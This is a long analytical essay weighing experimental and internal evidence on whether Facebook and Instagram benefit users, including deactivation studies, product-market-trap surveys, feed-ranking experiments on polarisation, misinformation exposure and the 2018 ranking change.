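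This is good evidence of what holds people's attention, but weaker evidence of what they value. A user may spend five seconds looking at a photograph of a friend's new baby and be happier to have seen it than anything else that week. If Facebook replaced some of these photographs with videos, she might spend just as much time on the app. Boasberg didn't have to settle what users value, because the legal question was whether Meta had a monopoly. He found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the apps of ten years ago, but he left open whether today's apps would be even better if Meta faced more competition.

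The percentages also exaggerate how much contact has declined. If someone spends 60 minutes a day on Instagram, 12 of them on friends' content, and Reels then add 29 minutes, the share that goes to friends drops from 20 per cent to about 13 per cent, though she sees as much of them as before. The court also found that connecting with friends is still an important part of both apps, and that much sharing has moved into private messages. Some contact between people who know each other has therefore moved to Messenger and WhatsApp. The mission describes those services fairly well, and much better than it describes a feed of strangers' videos. Someone who defends the feed therefore needs to show some other benefit, such as entertainment.

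The ruling may not be final, as the FTC filed a notice of appeal in January 2026 and still maintains that Meta holds an illegal monopoly. According to MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*, the agency has since argued that it only had to prove a monopoly at the time it sued. This argument about timing could succeed without changing the figures for how people spend their time.

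### What users stand to lose

The simplest evidence that people benefit from social media is that they want a lot of money to give it up. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks. The average was $47 for Instagram and $55 for TikTok, and about nine in ten users put a positive value on access. They did not test Facebook, but they describe these amounts as close to earlier estimates, which included Facebook. At $47 for four weeks, a year of Instagram would be worth about $600 to the average student. American students are not typical users, but if the estimate is even roughly right, the service is worth far more to users than the roughly $55 a year Meta earns in advertising from each daily user.

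Some benefits go to people who have few alternatives. A parent whose child has a rare disease may use a Facebook group to find the only other families in the same position. An emigrant can follow the lives of cousins she would never telephone, much as Mosseri described doing with his own relatives. Facebook makes such distant ties easy to keep up, and many would probably lapse without it. These benefits are also easy to miss in an average. If 2 per cent of users relied on a support group and would be one standard deviation (SD) worse off without it, losing the group would lower average well-being by only 0.02 SD, and a small improvement among everyone else would hide the loss.

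People also get news from Facebook. Someone who never looks for political news may still learn about an election because friends post about it. Unlike the other benefits, this one has appeared repeatedly in experiments in which people paid to leave Facebook ended up knowing less about the news.

### What happened when people left

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a time and compare them with users who stay. Random selection should make the two groups otherwise alike, unlike groups of people who decided for themselves whether to use Facebook.

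*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes the first large experiment in which people left Facebook, run in the four weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2018. About 1,600 people completed it. Those who left Facebook spent less time online and more time both watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Afterwards, they used Facebook less than the other participants did and valued it less than before.

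The extra time with family and friends matters most for Facebook's mission, because it suggests that Facebook had been replacing some in-person contact. After four weeks away, people also wanted less money to stay off Facebook for the next four, so their first answers may have overstated what they would lose.

Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues repeated the test during France's presidential election in April 2022 (*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, 2024). They offered a random half of 2,246 regular Facebook users €80 to deactivate their accounts until after the second round of voting. About half of those who left also got four messages of advice, for example on checking facts and staying civil. Among those who left without the advice, an index of eight questions about mood and life satisfaction rose by 0.05 standard deviations. Those who got the advice showed no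 clear improvement.

Knowledge of political news fell by 0.07 SD among the French participants who left Facebook without advice. They became worse at recognising true stories, while their belief in false ones hardly changed. Leaving had no detectable effect on how people felt about opposing parties or immigrants. The experiment's obvious weakness was that only a little over a third of the people paid to leave said midway through that they were not checking Facebook at all, though some may have misread the question. Arceneaux and colleagues compared everyone they had asked to leave with everyone they had not, so actually staying away could have a larger effect than they measured. When they pooled their results with those of earlier Facebook experiments, they found that leaving raised well-being by 0.05 SD and lowered political knowledge by 0.09 SD.

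Meta's researchers ran the largest experiment before the American presidential election of 2020, together with outside academics whom Meta did not pay. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on mood. The sample was 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on their platform.

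The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and everyone else $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups deactivated and knew the study was about deactivation, people were less likely to report feeling better merely because they had been told to leave. During the last five weeks, about 90 per cent of the $25 group used the platform on a given day, against 15 to 20 per cent of the $150 group. The researchers adjusted their estimates for those who had gone back.

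Before and after, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. The study looked at 61 outcomes, so some will appear to show effects by chance. After a correction for this, only the Facebook result was still clear.

These effects are small. A gain of 0.060 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 52nd. It is a little over a fifth of the average gain from psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which Allcott and colleagues put at 0.27 SD. The Facebook effect was larger among people over 35, and women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the results only suggest that some groups gained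 more.

Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that people who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram moved all their Instagram time to other apps. This makes it doubtful that Facebook was keeping people from their friends nearly as much as the 2018 self-reports had suggested. The gain in mood in 2020 probably came mostly from swapping one app for another, which implies that Facebook was slightly worse for people than whatever they did on their phones instead.

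All three experiments therefore found effects on well-being in the same direction, and none supports the idea that Facebook makes the ordinary user happier. But they test only part of what the company means by connection. Participants in France and in the 2020 study could keep using Messenger, so they lost the feed but kept their most direct way of reaching people. Anyone who depended heavily on a Facebook group could also turn down the offer, and fewer than one per cent of the people invited to the 2020 study completed it. Those who accepted $25 a week to leave presumably had less to lose by leaving.

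The experiments also removed individuals from Facebook while their friends stayed, and the effect could be quite different if everyone left together. Allcott and colleagues compare their results with a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin of Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when whole campuses gained access at once. That study found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, somewhat more than the gain from leaving in 2020. The comparison is rough because early Facebook had no news feed and a tiny fraction of its present users.

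### Why use does not prove benefit

Economists usually infer that people benefit from a product if they choose to use it, and Boasberg reasoned similarly about Reels. The inference assumes that people who don't use a product are no worse off when others do, which may be false for social media. A student who is not on Instagram may miss invitations and jokes because everyone else is on it, so she might join even though she would have been happier if Instagram had never existed. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap.

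Let u(1, X) be what a person gets from using a platform that a share X of other people also use, and let u(0, X) be what she gets from staying off it while they use it. Life without the platform, u(0, 0), is set at zero. The payment she would need to leave while the others stay is then u(1, X) − u(0, X), and the value to her of the platform's existence is u(1, X). If being left out is bad enough, the payment can be positive even though the value is negative.

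Bursztyn and colleagues first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts on their own. They then asked about a plan in which all participating students at the same university, including the respondent, would deactivate for four weeks. Students could say either how much they would want to be paid or how much they would pay to make it happen. The researchers promised to carry out the plan if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students. In the Instagram survey, participants put the chance of this at about 45 per cent, so their answers were not purely hypothetical.

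| Average for current users, four weeks | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $47 | $55 |
| Payment wanted to leave when others are also asked to | $37 | $39 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $6 | $24 |
| Share of users who put a negative value on the platform's existence | 46% | 60% |

The average student wanted $47 to give up Instagram alone, yet would have paid $6 for the whole campus to give it up. By the formula above, being left out cost the average user about $53 (47 + 6), more than the payment they had asked for. For TikTok the figure is about $79. The second row shows that users also value the platforms less when fewer of their friends are there, so the platforms do provide the ordinary benefits of a network.

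To check whether students simply enjoyed voting against big technology companies, the researchers asked the same questions about navigation apps, whose value stayed clearly positive even when everyone would lose access. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, add that only 5 per cent of respondents would prefer a world without navigation apps, while 57 per cent of Instagram users would prefer a world without Instagram. Among users who wanted both themselves and their network off the platform, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The survey answers do not perfectly match users' choices about money. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, although the choices of 60 per cent implied that they would.

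Boasberg dismissed as mere talk surveys in which users asked for more of their friends' posts. These results are hard to dismiss that way because the students' choices could cost them money. The bigger limitation is that they were American college students answering about two other platforms. Facebook has many older users, who may worry less about being left out, or may depend on it more for news of a club or a neighbourhood. A campus is also only part of a student's network.

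A second experiment supports the more general point that the effects of one person leaving a platform are a poor guide to the effects of everyone leaving. In January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues asked 900 young TikTok users how much they would value another app if they alone lost TikTok, and how much if everybody did (*Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, 2025). About as many people would value Snapchat more as would value it less if they alone lost TikTok, but if everybody lost it, the share who would value Snapchat more was about 15 percentage points larger than the share who would value it less, partly because people expected their friends to move there. This also limits what the deactivation experiments can show about a world without Facebook, since friends who all left would presumably find another way to keep in touch.

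If Facebook works at all like Instagram in this respect, its growth is doubtful evidence of the good that Bosworth claimed for it. Each person who joins makes the service a little more useful to those already on it and makes staying off it a little worse for everyone else. Some people will then join gladly, and others will join because they feel they have no choice. The company's growth figures would not show the difference, because a reluctant user adds as many links and sees as many advertisements as an eager one.

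## Effects on political division and false beliefs

Critics accuse Facebook of making people dislike their political opponents and of leading them to believe false claims. Zuckerberg conceded some of this in his 2017 letter, but he did not estimate how much harm the company had caused. A defence based on Facebook's mission depends on the size of that harm. Almost any benefit from connecting people would outweigh a very small harm, but if the harm is large, the company would have to show that the benefit is larger and that it could not have connected people in a less damaging way.

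Facebook might divide people in several ways. Friends tend to think alike, so a user may rarely see an opposing view. The ranking algorithm may favour hostile posts because people react to them. Sharing can also spread an inflammatory post to millions of people who have never heard of its author. Researchers have tested each possibility by changing the feeds of some randomly chosen users and comparing those users with the rest.

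### The experiments of 2020

Meta and outside academics paid some people to leave Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 American election. In the same project, they also ran experiments on people who stayed. From late September to late December, the researchers changed what these users saw in their feeds and surveyed them about politics.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, in place of the algorithm's selection. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their dislike of the other party, disagreement over policy and political knowledge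 did not differ significantly from those of users who kept the algorithm.

In another experiment, the researchers removed every reshared post from some users' Facebook feeds. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, these users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but were no less polarised. There was also some evidence that they knew less about the news, apparently because resharing had spread good information as well as bad.

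Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea of the echo chamber, in which people hear mostly from others who agree with them. They first measured how common this was among American adults who used Facebook at least once a month. The median user got 50.4 per cent of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7 per cent from those that leaned the other way. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. But political posts made up only about 7 per cent of the median user's feed, and news a similar share.

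The researchers then moved posts from like-minded sources further down the feed for half of 23,377 users. The share of content from such sources fell to 36.2 per cent, compared with 53.7 per cent for the other half. Posts from politically neutral sources filled more of the gap than posts from the other side did. Nyhan and colleagues looked at eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation, extreme views and belief in false claims, and found no measurable change in any of them. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, and seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03. Users in the altered group were also more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests that people's own tastes help to sustain an echo chamber.

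*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results of the deactivation experiment. Affective polarisation was 0.031 SD lower among people who left Facebook and 0.030 SD lower among those who left Instagram. Neither result passed the researchers' correction for testing many outcomes, so both could be due to chance. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD on disagreement over policy and on belief that the election was legitimate. They could not test how Facebook affected the later campaign to overturn the result, because Meta restored the accounts the day after the vote.

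People who left Facebook took part in politics less, by 0.167 standard deviations, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. They were about as likely to vote as before. The researchers also estimated that leaving Facebook reduced Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants by about 1.2 percentage points. An effect of this size could matter in a close election, but the estimate narrowly missed their threshold for significance, and they found no clear change in how participants felt about Trump.

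These results are weaker than those of the 2018 deactivation experiment, in which people who left Facebook became less polarised, mainly in their views on policy. Disagreement over policy fell by 0.10 SD. Dislike of the other side fell by 0.06 SD, which could have been chance. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the 2020 presidential campaign may have exposed people to a lot of politics whether or not they used Facebook. The two surveys also asked about different issues.

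### Doubts about the 2020 results

During the feed experiments, Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm, called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that these measures changed the comparison group's feed and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. The experiments may therefore have compared the chronological feed with a safer algorithm than Facebook normally ran.

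Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent around the time of the emergency measures. Suppose a user with the chronological feed saw 100 untrustworthy posts and a user with the algorithmic feed saw 59. If the measures had cut the second number by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them. The algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content, but the gap would have been only about half as large. This correction is rough because the measures covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

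In their original paper, Guess and colleagues fairly warned that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers could not tell from this that the system changed during the experiment. The criticism by Bagchi and colleagues seriously weakens any claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects users from misinformation. It does less damage to the finding on polarisation, because they measured what people saw and not how they felt about their opponents, though they argue that other results might also fail to replicate. The deactivation results are less exposed to the change in the system, since Meta restored the accounts just as the drop in untrustworthy news began.

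Another reason for caution is that turning an algorithm off may not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of these feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, some had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already had.

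Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of views about policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable shift in the other direction.

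Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people chose to follow. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched to it began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts, so their posts keep appearing in the chronological feed. The same could have happened on Facebook, where participants in the 2020 experiments had already spent years with an algorithm that influenced which pages and groups they found.

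This explanation does not support every charge against algorithms, because switching X's algorithm on had no significant effect on affective polarisation (dislike of the other party) either, though it did change people's views on current issues. The people who started with the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and more educated than the others. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for personality. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts in particular, and Facebook's may have had a different slant or none.

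### Changing which posts the algorithm favours

A chronological feed is an imprecise test of whether ranking divides people, because it removes some hostile posts that the algorithm would have promoted but also lets in more untrustworthy content. Researchers have since tried to change only users' exposure to hostile posts.

Ranking by engagement probably promotes divisive posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected with those that a chronological feed would have shown. The selected tweets expressed 0.24 SD more hostility towards the other political side, and they made readers feel 0.17 SD worse about that side. Among political tweets, the selected ones expressed 0.75 SD more anger. The study measured immediate reactions to particular tweets, so it doesn't show whether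 they had a lasting effect on people's attitudes.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested this over a longer period. They wrote a browser extension that altered participants' feeds on X, using a language model to score each political post for eight kinds of content, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, with feeds altered for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it.

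On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than people with unaltered feeds did, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, with plausible values from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first effect and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the second. But two separate experiments would be unlikely to move in opposite directions, each as predicted, if hostile posts had no effect. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. They surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so it is unclear how long the change lasted.

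About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes also had no measurable effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted posts. If that held for every platform, a company could make its feed less hostile at no commercial cost.

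Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test that included Facebook. They recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer, and altered their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. Each person had either the normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings:

- **Bridging:** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
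- **Bridging without toxicity:** did the same, and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- **Challenging stereotypes:** replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations of Democrats and Republicans.
- **Diverse approval:** replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
- **Added news:** inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with varied politics.

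Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations (SD). The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. Bridging without toxicity (0.042 SD) and added news (0.044 SD) each had a significant effect on their own. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in empathy for the other side, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

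People with altered feeds spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 SD), mainly when the ranking added news or challenged stereotypes. A less divisive feed would therefore have slightly reduced use of Facebook. A company that sells advertising has some reason to avoid even a small loss of attention, but this one seems too small to threaten the business.

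Stray and colleagues estimated that changing the ranking reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD, and Allcott and colleagues estimated that leaving Facebook reduced it by nearly the same amount, 0.031 SD. Only the first result was statistically significant, but the second would also have passed the usual threshold before Allcott and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The two teams measured polarisation with somewhat different questions, but most likely both changes reduce people's dislike of their opponents very slightly.

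The ranking experiments also bear on Bosworth's claim in 2021 that the good and the bad of bringing people together cannot be separated. The researchers changed only which posts people saw and in what order, without removing any friends or followers, and this changed how people felt about their political opponents. Some of the hostility therefore comes from choices about ranking, and a company could reduce it without disconnecting anyone. Bosworth's memo did not consider this less harmful alternative, although the benefit appears to be small.

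### How many people see false claims

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that public debate greatly exaggerates the problem. They say that most people see little false or extremist content, that those who see a lot have usually sought it out, and that there is no compelling evidence that it causes massive harm to society.

Budak and colleagues argue that big numbers mislead when given without a total for comparison. They cite the 126 million people who might have seen Russian posts before the 2016 election. This material made up 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds, or about one item in 25,000.

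Averages can mislead too, because a few people see most of the false content. During the 2016 campaign, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious websites. If 1,000 users saw 1,000 such links between them in the same pattern, the average would be one link each. But ten users would see 80 links each, and the other 990 would share the remaining 200, so most of them would see none.

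Budak and colleagues conclude that algorithms tend to push the average user towards more moderate content and to offer extreme content mainly to people who have looked for it. In experiments on YouTube, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) similarly found that brief exposure to one-sided recommendations did little to polarise viewers (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). Budak and colleagues still want companies held responsible for the small groups that consume the most false and extreme content, where they think the risk of violence and other real harm is greatest.

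Other researchers think the danger is being understated. Scientific American described a vigorous academic debate, in which another commentary in Nature called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people believe. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as misinformation. Most of the studies behind the low figures rate whole websites as trustworthy or untrustworthy, so they miss misleading stories in respectable newspapers.

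This omission can be very large. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how 13,206 links about vaccines affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against Covid-19. They ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how reading such stories changed their intentions, and used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of the rest. They then accounted for how many people had seen each link on Facebook.

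Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but few people saw them. Sceptical stories that nobody had flagged, many of them accurate, had 46 times as much effect in total. A hypothetical false story that put off 2 per cent of its one million readers would deter 20,000 people, while a milder but accurate story that put off 0.5 per cent of 50 million readers would deter 250,000.

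One of the most viewed links was a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a Covid vaccination. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, over six times the views of all the flagged links combined, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. The article was true, but its headline could easily lead readers to overestimate the risk. In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen estimated that unflagged sceptical content may have lowered users' intention to get vaccinated by 2.3 percentage points, or roughly three million people who might otherwise have had the vaccine. The estimate is rough, and people do not always do what they intend, but the harm would be considerable even if the figure were ten times too high.

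These findings contradict those of Budak and colleagues less than they might seem to, and Duncan Watts is an author of both papers. Outright falsehoods can be rare while misleading stories do widespread damage. Misleading stories are also much harder for Facebook to deal with, because few people would want it to delete accurate reports from major newspapers. Allen and colleagues see a real conflict with free expression. However, Facebook decides how widely its algorithm distributes a story, so it can reduce a story's reach without deleting it.

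The 2020 deactivation experiment gives more direct evidence about belief. People who left Facebook became 0.098 SD worse at telling real news events from invented ones. They may also have become 0.042 SD better at telling true statements from false ones then circulating, though this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The apparent improvement came from their answers about three false claims, including that the election had involved millions of fraudulent ballots. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.57 SD higher than other people on the same measure. In the French experiment of 2022, leaving Facebook hardly changed belief in false stories. The evidence that Facebook informs its users about the news is therefore stronger than the evidence that it misleads them, but it may do both.

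### What short experiments on individuals cannot show

In the deactivation experiments nearly everyone else stayed on Facebook, which matters for polarisation as it does for well-being. Let H(1, 1) be someone's hostility towards the other party when she and everyone else use Facebook, H(0, 1) her hostility when she alone has left, and H(0, 0) her hostility if Facebook did not exist. The experiments measure H(1, 1) − H(0, 1), but the claim that Facebook divided society is about H(1, 1) − H(0, 0). These differ by H(0, 1) − H(0, 0), the effect of other people's use on someone who doesn't use Facebook.

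This missing part could be larger than the measured part. Suppose politicians learn that attacks on their opponents spread well on Facebook, and so attack more often everywhere, including on television. If this makes everybody 5 degrees more hostile, and a person's own feed adds another 0.5 degrees, researchers will measure an effect of 0.5 degrees when the total is 5.5. The missing part could also be negative, for instance if Facebook made political life calmer in general by making friendships across party lines more common. Researchers cannot tell which is true from an experiment on individuals.

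The ranking experiments have the same limitation. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have a larger effect if a platform applied them to everyone, because politicians, journalists and other popular users would have a reason to post differently. The researchers also could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Both points are plausible, but neither is enough to estimate how much larger the effect would be.

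Short experiments are also weak evidence about effects that build up over years, though there is a limit to how fast such effects could grow. By the estimate Allcott and colleagues use for comparison, affective polarisation in the United States has risen by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. If every five weeks on Facebook added 0.031 SD, a year's use would add about 0.3 SD, roughly fifteen times the actual yearly rise, so the effect cannot accumulate at that rate. It could grow much more slowly, or it could come early in a person's use of Facebook and then persist, which would make it almost undetectable in a test on longtime users. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results depended on how long ago people had joined.

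The researchers also note that reducing a harmful influence may not have the opposite effect of increasing it. For ethical reasons, they only reduced the amount of like-minded content. Increasing it might have made people more polarised, just as switching X's algorithm on had effects that switching it off did not reverse.

An average can hide serious harm to a few people, or the benefit of a support group. An average effect of 0.03 SD could mean that 5 per cent of people changed by 0.6 SD and the rest didn't change at all. Nyhan and colleagues made 272 comparisons between different kinds of users and found no group with a significant effect. But people deeply involved in extremist groups may be too few to show up in such comparisons, and may be unlikely to volunteer for a study. The Facebook users who joined the deactivation experiment were more liberal and more interested in politics than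 users in general, although the researchers adjusted for this.

Nearly all the participants in these experiments lived in the United States. Budak and colleagues warn that the harm may be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where platforms have invested less in limiting extreme content and have more trouble detecting it in less common languages. Critics accused Facebook of contributing to mass violence in Myanmar, an accusation that surveys of American voters cannot test. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, planned to study more than 8,000 people in 23 countries during 2026. Participants would cut down on social media for only two weeks, so the study could not detect slow changes.

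Much of the evidence also depends on Meta's cooperation. Michael Wagner, a professor whom the 2020 project appointed to assess its independence, called the studies rigorous and transparent but, as Iyer reports, concluded that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence" of the researchers. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics points out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) that such collaborations are rare. Browser extensions let researchers work without a company's permission, but the company can still change its algorithm during an experiment without telling them.

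### "Facebook divided society" and "Facebook did no harm"

The claim that Facebook divided society goes well beyond this evidence, at least for the United States. By the estimate Stray and colleagues cite, Americans' dislike of the other party has been growing for about four decades, and Facebook has existed for only about half that time. If Facebook's entire contribution were an effect of 0.03 SD, it would account for about a year and a half of the rise. Someone who thinks it did much more has to rely on slow or indirect effects, such as changes in how politicians behave. These effects may well exist, but the experiment could not have detected them, so it provides no evidence for them.

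The claim that Facebook did no harm is harder to defend. A small effect on polarisation does not rule out a larger effect on vaccination, which misleading stories on Facebook may have discouraged among a very large number of people, or on the small groups that see most of the false and extreme content. Even the polarisation results are compatible with a small harm to each of a very large number of people, since 231 million people in the United States used Facebook every month in late 2020.

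The results also do not suggest that Facebook is achieving the aim it adopted in 2017, to bring the world closer together. If it were, people who left the platform should have grown colder towards their political opponents, but researchers found no sign of this in the American and French deactivation experiments.

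## What Facebook knew about harms and what it did

Facebook's own staff studied political division, false claims and users' well-being, in some cases years before outside researchers could run comparable experiments. Critics say that the company ignored what its staff found, and the company denies it. A company ignores a harm, in the sense used here, if it meets three conditions:

1. It had evidence of the harm.
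2. It had a workable remedy, meaning one that would reduce the harm without wrecking the service.
3. It declined the remedy for reasons other than doubt about the evidence.

A carmaker that learns its door latches sometimes fail and keeps using them to save $5 a car meets all three conditions. If it keeps them because its engineers think the test was faulty, it does not meet the third. A company can also meet all three for a respectable reason, such as that the remedy would silence people who had done nothing wrong. Meeting the conditions shows that a company knowingly accepted a harm, but how much blame it deserves depends on its reason.

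Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that employees leaked or plaintiffs obtained through lawsuits. These documents are good evidence of what staff wrote, but weaker evidence of what executives thought.

### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). The news feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and brands. This change followed directly from Facebook's mission. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as making the feed "more about connecting with people".

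Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to show that the company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Both motives could be sincere. In a training video, an employee said that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

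To count meaningful interactions, Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5 points, and a significant comment or reshare 30 points. It then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The table shows the points, before any multiplier, for two invented posts that 100 people see.

| Interaction | Points each | Friend's graduation photograph | Angry post about a politician |
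|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 40 (40 points) | 5 (5 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 6 (30 points) | 10 (50 points) |
| Significant comments | 30 | 1 (30 points) | 5 (150 points) |
| Reshares with text | 30 | 0 | 2 (60 points) |
| Total | | 47 (100 points) | 22 (265 points) |

The photograph gets more than twice as many interactions, but the angry post gets more than two and a half times as many points. The algorithm used predicted interactions instead of actual ones, but the arithmetic is similar. The multipliers could reverse the result. If interactions between friends counted three times as much as those between strangers, and only strangers were quarrelling, the photograph would outscore the angry post by 300 to 265. If the quarrel were also among friends, the angry post would score 795 to the photograph's 300. A long insult could earn as many points as a long message of congratulations,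 so the score measured how strongly people responded, not whether the exchange did them any good.

Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Tests in August 2018 found that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

### What staff found

Before the launch, one employee warned that giving reactions five times the weight of likes might produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. A BuzzFeed list mocking white people had drawn 13,000 shares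 and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled.

Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties. In an April 2019 report, they wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had pushed its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new scoring favoured.

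Each of these findings has a weakness. BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018 and had an interest in reversing the change. Politicians may blame an algorithm to excuse their own nastiness. Harmful posts could also have been common among reshares before 2018. But the complaints came from people with different interests and matched what Facebook's data scientists saw. The parties' accounts are also evidence of the indirect harm that the outside experiments on ranking could not measure.

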